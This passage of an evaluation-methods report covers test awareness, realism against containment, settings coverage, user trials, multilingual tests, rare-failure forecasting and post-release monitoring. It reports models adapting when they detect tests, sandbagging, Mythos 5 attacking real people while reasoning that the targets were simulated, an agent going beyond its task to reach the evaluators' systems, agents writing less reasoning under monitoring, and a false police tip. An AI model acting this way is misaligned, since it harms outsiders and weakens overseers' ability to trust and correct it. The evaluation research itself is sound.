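Even the 7% bound is optimistic, because it holds only if the model suspected no test in any of the 40 quiet runs. If it had silently suspected a test in half of them, 20 would remain and the bound would rise to about 14%. If it had suspected a test in all 40, there would be no bound. The quiet runs may also be unusual, for example because they involved the easiest tasks and offered little temptation.

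The assumption about the other 960 runs is pessimistic, though. If an experiment like the one with o3 found that suspicion made no difference, the evaluator could count all 1,000 runs and return to 0.3%. Such an experiment may therefore be more useful than another thousand runs that the model will probably recognise as tests.

### Making scenarios more realistic

OpenAI said in December 2026 that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested. The obvious remedy is to remove the clues. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) advises developers to make a test's data and tool responses realistic, because inconsistencies can reveal the test. For example, a simulated company might have a payroll file with 50 employees but email accounts for only three.

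The computer that runs the test can also contain clues that it is a test. UK AISI put an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with almost no access to the outside network, and asked it to find out what it could. From domain names and security certificates, the agent identified the institute by name. It also worked out the operator's full name and reconstructed a timeline of the institute's research. Because the agent was told to investigate, the experiment doesn't show how often a model would look for such clues by itself. But an agent that found the name of a testing institute could infer that it was being tested with little need to study the scenario.

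UK AISI has also built more lifelike scenarios. With Anthropic, it simulated the use of models inside an AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. It tested four Claude models, including early versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Models really do this kind of work, so the setting is not suspicious in itself.

Some clues that a model is being tested are part of what the evaluator wants to test. To find out whether a model will sandbag, an evaluator has to give it a reason to, such as saying that a high score might lead to its removal, which few real users mention. If Apollo Research's comparison samples differed only in the stated consequences, those consequences made GPT-5.5 suspicious, and better file names and tidier data wouldn't have helped much.

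Evaluators also need a way to tell whether a revised scenario is more convincing. If they keep the versions that draw the fewest suspicious remarks, they may select scenarios in which the model suspects a test but doesn't mention it. They can also copy the finished run and ask the model in that copy whether it suspected a test, which gives a second measure with different weaknesses.

### Building tests from real usage

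Evaluators can build tests from real usage instead of inventing scenarios. OpenAI calls these tests production evaluations. In the simplest form, the evaluator takes a past conversation, cuts it off before the model's reply and has the new model write that reply instead. The prompt then contains a real person's words, including the typos and unexplained details that a test writer would have to make up.

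Real prompts can still make a model suspect that it is being evaluated. Before Donnelly and colleagues trained it, Qwen3.5-27B voiced this suspicion in 9.5% of conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with chatbots. Some of these suspicions may have been correct, since users often test a chatbot's limits for fun. The sensible target for a test is therefore the rate of suspicion in ordinary use, which may be well above zero.

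Agents are harder to test in this way. If the new model takes a different action from the old one, the record doesn't contain the computer's response, so testers have to simulate it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues restarted a real run from partway through and had an AI simulator, with no internet access, produce the missing responses from information in the original transcripts. Although the test started from a real record, GPT-6 Astra was so aware of the simulation that they left its results out of this part of the study.

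Most real conversations are available only to the developer, and users may not want outside evaluators to read them. Past conversations also contain few of the high-stakes situations that worry evaluators most, and none of the situations that will arise only when people trust a more capable model with more power. Tests from real usage are most useful for estimating how often a model commits ordinary faults, such as deceiving a user about whether it finished a task.

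### Suppressing the suspicion

Steering changes the model's activations while leaving the scenario as it is, so that the model treats a test more like real use. To find out whether this works, Hua and colleagues (2025) needed a model known to behave differently in tests, so they trained one to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) during evaluations but not in ordinary use. The model learned to treat any interaction with a fictional evaluation company as a test. According to Donnelly and colleagues, steering the model towards ordinary use reduced the type hints. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also describes the steered model as behaving the same way during a test as it did with real users.

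This is good evidence that steering can undo a learned response to tests. But the researchers had themselves trained the model to add type hints, which is a harmless behaviour with a simple trigger. A frontier model may recognise a test from dozens of small clues, and one direction in its activations may not capture all of them.

Apollo Research reports that some forms of misaligned behaviour increased when Anthropic steered Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in this way. If the steering worked as intended, the ordinary tests had made these models look somewhat better behaved than they were. But the steering itself may have caused the misbehaviour. Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering made Qwen3-32B return empty responses, and weaker steering could presumably do subtler harm.

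An evaluator can partly separate these explanations by steering the model just as strongly in random directions. If random steering causes as much misbehaviour, the increase is weak evidence about awareness. It would also help to show that the steered model still does well on ordinary tasks, and that it behaves more like the model in records of real use, where those exist.

Outside evaluators generally can't steer closed models. Apollo Research wants developers who use steering in their own tests to offer outsiders an equivalent service. The developer could keep the weights and provide a switch that suppresses the model's recognition of the test, so outsiders could repeat a test with and without the suppression. They would still have to trust the developer's choice of steering direction.

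### When a model takes the real world for a test

The opposite mistake is to treat a real situation as a test. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents that had occurred during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected it to the open internet, and it acted on real systems. Anthropic searched its records for signs of internet access and had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that the search flagged. Claude found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

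The July incident at UK AISI had a different cause. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access, to match what a capable human attacker would have. Nothing broke out of the sandbox. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of its 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

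Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues at UK AISI investigated whether an honest mistake explained its behaviour. They took a summary of the model's work from just before it acted and added facts suggesting that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let one copy of the model continue the task and asked another copy direct questions. After about four additions, the questioned copy usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. The copy that continued the task went on with the attack in every sample, even after 16 additions.

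The model often justified its actions by arguing that the target was simulated, and many of these arguments were plainly invalid. For instance, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the project's maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, a pattern they call motivated reasoning. A false belief about the situation therefore explains at most part of the behaviour.

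Most of the other models in the study also attacked in situations where they said, when questioned, that attacking would harm real people. But the whole follow-up was simulated, so a model that dismissed the harm as simulated was right. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said that nothing is real. This is sensible because some models say the same thing during real use, and an evaluator who excused every such case would have excused the behaviour that led to the incident.

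Suspicion can therefore make a model behave better or worse, depending on what it thinks the test is for. It may be more willing to attack targets if it believes they are simulated for a hacking exercise, but it will generally hold back if it believes its alignment is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues saw no attacks from the newer Claude Opus 5.5 in this part of the study, but its reasoning showed more awareness of a possible alignment test, which may partly explain the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness made the newer models behave better. Repeating the test with awareness suppressed would help settle this.

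In its report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

### Realism against containment

UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after its incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume, with tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring and redesigned tests. Staff must now justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default. Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations.

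These controls make accidents less likely, but they can also make tests less realistic. An agent that cannot open a popular website, or finds that every page dates from the same day, has another reason to suspect a test. Scores may also fall if agents cannot download tools, which was part of the reason UK AISI had allowed internet access. Real attackers will have those tools. Evaluators can limit these effects by installing common tools in advance and allowing access to a short list of sites, but they then have to guess what the model will need.

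Some precautions have little or no effect on a test's realism. Live monitoring doesn't change the model's input, as long as nobody mentions it. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew they were being monitored.

Evaluators can also check that a task has a legitimate solution. In some of UK AISI's runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the task's scope. UK AISI describes another hacking test that a misconfiguration had made impossible. In its persistent attempts to cheat, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. This triggered a security alert but did no damage. Fixing such errors removes one cause of misbehaviour and makes the test a better measure of ability. Some danger remains, since some agents in the July incident misbehaved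 despite having the instructions they needed.

Explicit rules are harder to judge. UK AISI had not told its agents to avoid manipulating people or acting against outsiders, because it was unclear whether models with alignment training needed such instructions. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary of Mythos 5's work, attacks occurred in 3 of 25 samples, down from every sample. A rule can therefore prevent most of the harm, but the test then measures whether the model obeys an order rather than whether it respects outsiders unprompted. Telling a model that everything is simulated has worse drawbacks, because it reveals the test and, if containment fails, gives the model a false reason to be careless.

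Much of the conflict between realism and containment comes from using one test for two purposes. Evaluators can measure hacking ability on a closed network with good tools, where recognising the test does little harm as long as the model tries its best. To measure propensity, they need the model to find the people and consequences believable, but the attack doesn't have to work, so a simulator can replace the internet. GPT-6 Astra's awareness of UK AISI's simulator suggests that propensity tests currently need the most improvement.

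## Covering the settings in which the model will be used

Even a model that never recognised that it was being tested could behave well in every setting evaluators tried and badly in others. Evaluators therefore need to know which features of a setting change a model's behaviour, and they have to choose among far more settings than they can test.

### Tools and system instructions

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on the same harmful requests in different settings, using requests from AgentHarm, a public test of AI agents. In the simplest setting, the model could only chat. Another added a system prompt (standing instructions from whoever runs the model) that encouraged it to act as an agent, but gave it no tools. The other settings gave it tools and told it either to answer in words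 or to act. The table shows how often the models refused, including the model whose behaviour changed most and the one whose behaviour changed least.

| Setting | Average of eight models | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 92% | 94% | 94% |
| Agent-style system prompt, no tools | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| Tools available, told to answer in words | 77% | 55% | 87% |
| Tools available, told to act | 53% | 10% | 78% |

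The system prompt had little effect by itself, but the tools had a large one. An evaluator who tested the models only in chat would have rated Llama and Gemma as equally safe. When tools were available, the models' activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the signal had to be much stronger before the models refused.

Part of the drop could come from a difference in scoring. An AI judge rated the replies in the two versions without tools, while a program looked for harmful tool calls in the other two. This difference doesn't affect the fall from 77% to 53%, because the program scored both versions.

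Stronger models show the same effect, though it may be smaller. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models with harmful requests that combined text and images. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to refuse 13.6% of them without tools and 18.1% with tools, and the average increase across models was 5.7 percentage points. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts and found that a model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted the safety of its tool calls. In the worst case, the gap was 66% of the requests that a model had refused in chat.

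### Wording, format and length

In early 2026 Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health, a medical chatbot, gave insufficiently urgent advice in 51.6% of emergencies. In their test, the chatbot had to choose a letter from A (stay at home) to D (go to an emergency department now) and could not ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues investigated how much this format affected the results. On an asthma case they had written, GPT-5.2 chose the correct letter in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When these models could answer in their own words, they recommended emergency care every time. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

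That was an extreme case. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also ran the original study's 60 cases through six models, in both the original wording and a patient's wording, with and without requiring the model to answer with a letter. The table shows how often the advice was acceptable.

| | Forced letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient's wording | 84.4% | 78.7% |

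The differences here were small. Switching to free text lowered scores by about 1 point with the original wording and nearly 6 points with the patient's wording, so testing wording and format separately would have missed part of the effect.

Some of the difference also came from the grading. The 51.6% figure came from variants of only four emergency cases. On the basic versions of those four, the models' advice was scored as too relaxed in 17% of runs with the original format and 50% with a patient's wording and free text. But every free-text answer scored this way told the patient to get care the same day. The AI judges had to fit that advice into the four options, and chose "within 24–48 hours" rather than "now". An evaluator who reads only the score can't tell whether the format changed the advice or only its grade.

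The length of a conversation also affects how well a model performs. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task. The models performed 39% worse on average when they received the instructions over several messages instead of all at once. They guessed at missing details early on, relied on those guesses and did not recover. These models are old now, so the size of the drop may have changed, but a test that gives all the instructions in one message would still miss the problem.

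### Later training, other agents and the user

The organisation that deploys a model may train it further. This can make the model less reliable with little change in its benchmark scores, as happened with the models that researchers trained to sound warm. A developer's results may therefore not apply to a customer's version.

An agent also reads text written by other people and other agents, and some of it may contain instructions meant to hijack the agent. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) planted such instructions in files, websites and social media profiles. The agents sometimes treated the planted instruction as ordinary text and copied it without obeying it. This counted as a pass, although a more realistic attack might have worked.

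The details users choose to mention can change a model's behaviour. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites another result from the ChatGPT Health study. When a patient's message said that family or friends had played down the symptoms, the advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7. An effect of that size would raise a 10% chance to 57%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 36.6, but even the lower end would raise a 10% chance to 29%.

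### Medical advice with real users

In all these tests a researcher wrote the user's side of the conversation. Real users decide what to tell the model, which parts of the answer to believe and what to do next. The effect of giving them a model is

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it

where both rates belong to people. A benchmark, which tests the model alone, measures neither.

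Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues measured both in a February 2026 *Nature Medicine* study. They recruited 1,298 members of the British public and used ten medical scenarios written by doctors. According to 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds*, one scenario described a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and another a new mother who was constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to act as though they were facing the problem at home, name the likely conditions and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use any source they liked, such as a search engine.

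Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that the models, tested alone, identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure, and *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs* describes them as worse than the controls at identifying conditions.

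The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out why. Participants often left out important facts or got them wrong, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) adds that small changes in a question could produce very different answers, and that users struggled to separate good advice from bad when a reply contained both.

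The participants were not ill, and real patients might try harder or panic. The three models are also far behind those of late 2026, which may be better at drawing out missing facts. But test scores can't show whether they are, because the old models already identified 94.9% of the conditions when given all the details. A higher score on that test would be almost no evidence that users had become safer.

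Expertise doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs* also describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to a model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians, although the model did well on its own.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* suggests testing the stage before the user has a clear question. Doctors handle this stage by taking a history. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis a doctor reached from the referral letter and the history matched the final one in 66 cases. The paper's four test conversations open with incomplete, misspelled and harmless-sounding messages and reveal the danger gradually. Such conversations are much cheaper than a trial and would catch a model that never asks for missing information. They would not show whether people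 follow the advice, and Bean and colleagues warn that simulated users failed to predict the difficulties real users had.

### Novices in a laboratory

The same gap affects estimates of harm. METR (2026) recounts that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But nobody knew whether the model could help a beginner do the physical work.

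*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received a goal for each task but no protocol, list of materials or human help. The main measure was whether they completed three tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

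Four of the 77 people with models finished all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people finished that the result is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have more than doubled the completion rate or cut it by about three-quarters.

Other measures suggested a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a benefit of about 1.4 times on a typical task (range 0.74 to 2.62). The models explained routine procedures well but often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

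Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, got a very different result with models of about the same age. On eight sets of biology problems that needed only a computer, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets where the researchers could compare the two groups. Yet the models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

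Models with strong test scores therefore provided no detectable benefit to people seeking medical advice, a large benefit to novices working at a computer, and at most a modest benefit to those working in a laboratory. No one could have predicted these differences from the scores alone.

Trials with people have serious limits of their own. Hong and colleagues published their results almost six months after the last session, by which time developers had released stronger models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* concludes that such trials do not fit commercial release schedules and proposes running them separately, ideally every six months, to check what benchmark scores mean. It says the main shortage is of skilled staff rather than money. It also says nobody yet knows whether trials overstate or understate the real effect. The novices had a free laboratory,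 which a real attacker might lack, but they had only eight weeks and no colleagues to ask. Because a trial's warning could come too late, GovAI advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are urgently needed.

### Government institutes' tests across languages

Language affects both what a model can do and how safely it behaves. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Costa-jussà, 2026) translated a test of AI agents into ten languages and tried it on seven agents. All seven scored lower than in English, by 8.8 to 18.4 points, and the gap remained in larger models. Most of the loss came from co-ordinating tools rather than from calculation. The translations were largely automatic and experts checked only some of them, so translation errors may account for part of the loss.

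Government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom have tested model safety in two joint exercises. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the earlier one, which tested two older open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Human reviewers judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, with the weakest results on attempts to bypass safeguards. On privacy, however, English was behind the best language by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

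The second exercise, which Seah and colleagues report, gave two unnamed models tools and tested them in nine languages for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The stronger model passed between 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the weaker one between 14% and 35%. The stronger model did better in English, but the weaker one did not, and no language was consistently safest across all kinds of task.

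These figures are hard to compare, partly because each one rests on a single run of 156 tasks. At a pass rate near 46%, the average for the stronger model, chance alone gives a margin of about 8 points either way for one language and about 11 for the difference between two. The spread from 33% to 57% is probably more than luck, but the languages also differed in ways that had nothing to do with the models:

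- The translators had to decide which parts of the tools' code to translate. Sometimes they changed a name in the task but not in the tool, and the tool failed.
- A pass required competence as well as restraint. In English, the agents failed to carry out around 30% of the harmless tasks, which lowered their safety scores.
- The institutes disagreed about borderline tasks, such as sending a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Some reviewers forced a verdict where others marked the task as impossible to assess.

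AI judges made the comparison even harder. One disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both were usually too lenient, and disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Evaluators who use an AI judge because they can't find speakers of a language may therefore get the least reliable results in the languages where human reviewers are hardest to find.

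Even a perfect translation can change what a prompt tests. In the first exercise, Canadian reviewers of the Cantonese answers found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not describe an offence in Canada, where his copyright had expired. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture. This makes each test more realistic but makes results harder to compare across languages, because the task is no longer the same.

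Local experts are best placed to make these adaptations, but they had limited influence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) calls the first exercise "extractive collaboration". Kenya reviewed the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, but it did not choose the models or the measures, and the records show no direct access to the models. In the second exercise, Kenya contributed ten fraud tasks with their own tools.

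### The size of the full grid

Suppose a developer expects customers to use a model in 10 languages, 5 harnesses, 4 sets of tools, 3 styles of instruction and 2 safeguard settings. The number of combinations is

10 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 1,200

By the rule of three, bounding the failure rate at 1% takes 300 runs without a failure. Doing this for all 1,200 combinations takes 360,000 runs. At $10 each, roughly the average for UK AISI's longer hacking runs, they would cost $3.6 million. If a person spent five minutes checking each run, that would take 30,000 hours. Testing every combination with five kinds of user would multiply the runs, cost and hours by five.

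Testing the full grid would still miss some bad settings. If all 1,200 combinations failed in exactly 1% of runs, about 60 would show no failures by chance. To be 95% confident that every combination fails less than 1% of the time, the developer would need about 1,000 runs without a failure for each, or 1.2 million in total.

### Choosing which settings to test

The approach that takes the least testing is to draw settings at random in proportion to expected use. If 300 runs all succeed, they bound the failure rate across all use at 1%, however many combinations of settings there are. But an average can hide failures that affect a small group of users. Suppose requests in Telugu with a particular set of tools account for 0.1% of use and always fail. There is a 74% chance that a sample of 300 will include none of them. Out of a million requests, 1,000 would fail, all from that same group of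 users.

Evaluators can instead put more runs where failures would do more harm. If a setting accounts for a share *w* of use, does harm *h* per failure and has *n* runs without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of *w* × *h* × 3/*n* on its expected harm per request. The sum of these bounds is lowest when each setting gets runs in proportion to √(*wh*). Suppose 99% of requests are ordinary office work, where a failure does 1 unit of harm, and 1% control industrial equipment, where it does 1,000. Out of 3,000 runs, allocating by share of use gives the equipment 30, while the square-root rule gives it about 2,280. This lowers the total bound from about 1 unit per request to less than 0.02. However, the evaluator has to estimate the harm in advance, and a wrong estimate puts runs in the wrong settings.

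Varying several features at once also helps. Software testers often choose a small set of combinations in which every pair of options appears together at least once. In this example 50 combinations are enough, because pairing every language with every harness takes 50 (10 × 5) and the other features can vary alongside them. At 300 runs each, that makes 15,000 runs instead of 360,000. Every language still gets 1,500 runs, enough to reveal whether the model does badly in that language in general. But this method can miss a fault that appears only when three particular options are combined. Language, tools and safeguards alone have 80 combinations, so 50 settings must leave at least 30 untested.

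Automated search looks for settings in which the system fails. A program might try each of the 1,200 combinations ten times, then concentrate on those that fail. A setting that fails 20% of the time has an 89% chance of showing at least one failure in ten runs, while one that fails 1% of the time has only about a 10% chance. The first pass therefore takes 12,000 runs and finds most of the settings with high failure rates but few of those with low ones. The program could also use an AI system to invent wordings or user behaviour that nobody had listed. Because the search selects for failures, its results don't estimate how often the system fails in ordinary use. Evaluators need fresh runs to measure the failure rate in any setting the search finds.

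The deploying organisation can skip most of the combinations because it knows which settings it will use. A hospital that offers one chatbot in two languages, with one harness, one set of tools, one style of instruction and the safeguards on, needs to test only two of the 1,200 combinations, which takes 600 runs. It can also test with its own staff and patients, and keep monitoring the chatbot once it is in use. But many organisations lack the skill to write good tests, and if each keeps its results private, the next hospital may discover the same fault only when it occurs there.

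### What to test upstream

The best-known case for testing in context is *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger et al., 2023). It argues that testing a model's capabilities is necessary but not sufficient, because harm also depends on who uses the system, for what purpose and in what surroundings. It proposes two further layers of evaluation, one for people's interaction with the system and one for its effects on society. The medical study supports this argument, since gaps in the models' knowledge were not what limited people's performance.

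Some dangers do not depend on which customer uses the model. If a model can plan a cyberattack, testing that ability again in every hospital and bank would be wasteful. The developer can test it once, before anyone builds on the model, and is better equipped to do so because it has versions of the model that don't refuse, a large budget and specialist staff.

Both arguments are right, but about different risks, depending on who chooses the setting. An attacker picks whichever setting works best, so the evaluator of a dangerous capability only needs to find the strongest one. All of Costa-jussà's agents did best in English, which suggests that testing in one language will often be enough. Ordinary users take the setting they are given, and a patient who writes in Telugu gets no benefit from the model's good behaviour in English, so somebody has to test the model in Telugu.

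Safeguards against misuse need to be tested in the widest range of settings, because an attacker can use whichever language or tool the safeguards cover least well and translate the answer afterwards. A developer who tests them only in English chat may miss the easiest way around them.

Evaluators also need to test capability again after each substantial change to the system. A customer who adds tools, a better harness or further training may give the system abilities that the developer never measured. The laboratory trial also shows that even a general capability like knowledge of virology is not a direct measure of what a novice can do with it.

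*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, published on the OECD's website, proposes dividing the work by role, with different tests for organisations that develop, modify or deploy a model. It also recommends balancing standard tests, which companies can use across borders, with tests adapted to local languages and uses. Several companies pledged at the 2026 AI Impact Summit in India to improve multilingual and contextual evaluation. For the division to work, developers have to tell customers which settings they tested, so that a hospital offering its chatbot in Telugu knows whether the model has been tested in that language.

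## Estimating rare failures and watching the system in use

However well evaluators choose their settings, a test covers far fewer requests than a popular model receives in a day. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million. The chance that at least one such answer appears in 10,000 test runs is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

A model that gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million will give about 100 such answers a day if it handles 100 million queries daily. A test of 10,000 runs with no failures doesn't rule this out. By the rule of three, it shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.03%, which would allow up to 30,000 failures a day. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take three million runs without a failure, and a person or an automated grader would have to check every one.

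Evaluators can get more information out of each test query and extrapolate, or they can keep watching once people are using the system.

### Forecasting from near misses

Most tests record only whether the model failed. A query that would produce a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts then looks the same as one that never would. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the difference between such queries to predict failures that the test never saw. Their method has five steps:

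1. Draw a sample of queries, say 1,000, from the same source as the expected use. For each query, estimate the probability *p* that the model's output will be bad.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p* and is easier to extrapolate.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Plot the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high against the score itself, and fit a straight line with slope *a* and constant *b*.
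4. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of queries expected in use. This gives *Q*, the forecast score of the worst query.
5. Convert *Q* back to a probability.

In symbols, the last two steps are

ln(1/*n*) = *aQ* + *b*, so *Q* = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

forecast *p* = exp(−exp(−*Q*))

(The paper prints a minus sign before *b* in the solution for *Q*, apparently by mistake.) The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extreme events such as record floods. The largest values drawn from many different distributions follow one of three patterns, and the method assumes the Gumbel pattern.

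The formula is easier to follow with probabilities written as powers of ten, because each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a *p* of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a *p* of 10⁻⁴, so the exponent shrinks by a third. Shrinking it by another third gives about 1 in 460 for the worst query in 10,000, and repeating the step gives about 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000. An attacker who found that last query would need about 60 tries on average to cause a failure, although the original 1,000 queries would probably have produced none.

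Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 chemical and 9 biological substances, generating 100,000 queries for each to check the forecasts. When they predicted the worst of 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sample sizes and models in this experiment, 72% were that close. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and this method's were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

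A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is good enough to show that a danger deserves attention, but a forecast of 1 in 1,000 could still mean 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. Most of the experiments measured only the log-probability of one fixed sentence. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 whole answers for each query and searched them for key words. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. An evaluator with only black-box access would need this kind of repeated sampling.

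The method assumes that real queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study cases where this is false. Attackers change their wording when an attempt fails, and users find new uses for a more capable model, so a forecast based on last month's conversations could be far too low. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, but going from 1,000 test queries to 100 million real ones requires a factor of 100,000. Because the line depends on just ten queries, an unusual sample can tilt it. Developers can reduce these problems by repeating the forecast with fresh queries after release.

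### What observation after release adds

With a staged release, a developer gives the model to a small group first and widens access gradually. If the first users send a million queries a day, a one-in-a-million failure is 99.9% likely to occur at least once within a week. At that stage it affects about one query a day, instead of the 100 it would affect if users sent 100 million. But early users may differ from later ones. The selected organisations that first received Claude Mythos 5.1 probably included few people who would try to misuse it. Someone also has to notice the failure before the developer widens access.

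Developers can look for failures in real conversations without having staff read them. Anthropic's Clio system, for example, uses a language model to summarise each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and then groups similar summaries. Staff see only groups above a minimum size. This can reveal uses that no tester thought of, but the minimum size that protects privacy also hides rare events. For example, a hundred failures a day might never form a group if they were scattered across languages and subjects.

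An automated monitor that scores every conversation is better at finding rare failures, provided its designers know what to look for. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview found clearly dishonest behaviour in less than 0.0002% of outputs, according to hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior*. At 100 million outputs a day, that rate could still mean up to 200 cases daily, and it includes only cases the monitor recognised. The same monitoring found no sandbagging, but this is weak evidence of its absence because successful sandbagging is hard to spot.

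Incident reports from users, researchers and people harmed by a system can reveal consequences that never appear in a conversation, such as whether a patient followed bad advice. The reports miss failures that nobody notices or connects with AI. They also can't show how often the system fails, because 50 reports could come from 50 failures or from 50,000, and only the developer knows how many requests the system handled.

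Retesting deals with changes in the system. UK AISI suggests retesting when a model exceeds the previous best on general benchmarks, even during training, and when a developer adds tools, a longer context window or a fine-tuning service. Advances by third parties can also justify a new test, because a better public harness can make an unchanged model more dangerous. But repeating the old test can miss the same problems again, and outside evaluators can't respond to an update the developer hasn't announced.

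In each case the developer holds the data that would show how common a failure is: the conversations, the number of requests, the monitors' alerts and the version of the system that produced each answer. Outsiders can collect examples and test the public product, which is often enough to prove that a failure exists but rarely enough to estimate its rate.

### How long detection can take

Having the data does not guarantee that a developer will notice a failure quickly. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small public model, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On one of these, a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a killing, as Anderson (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*.

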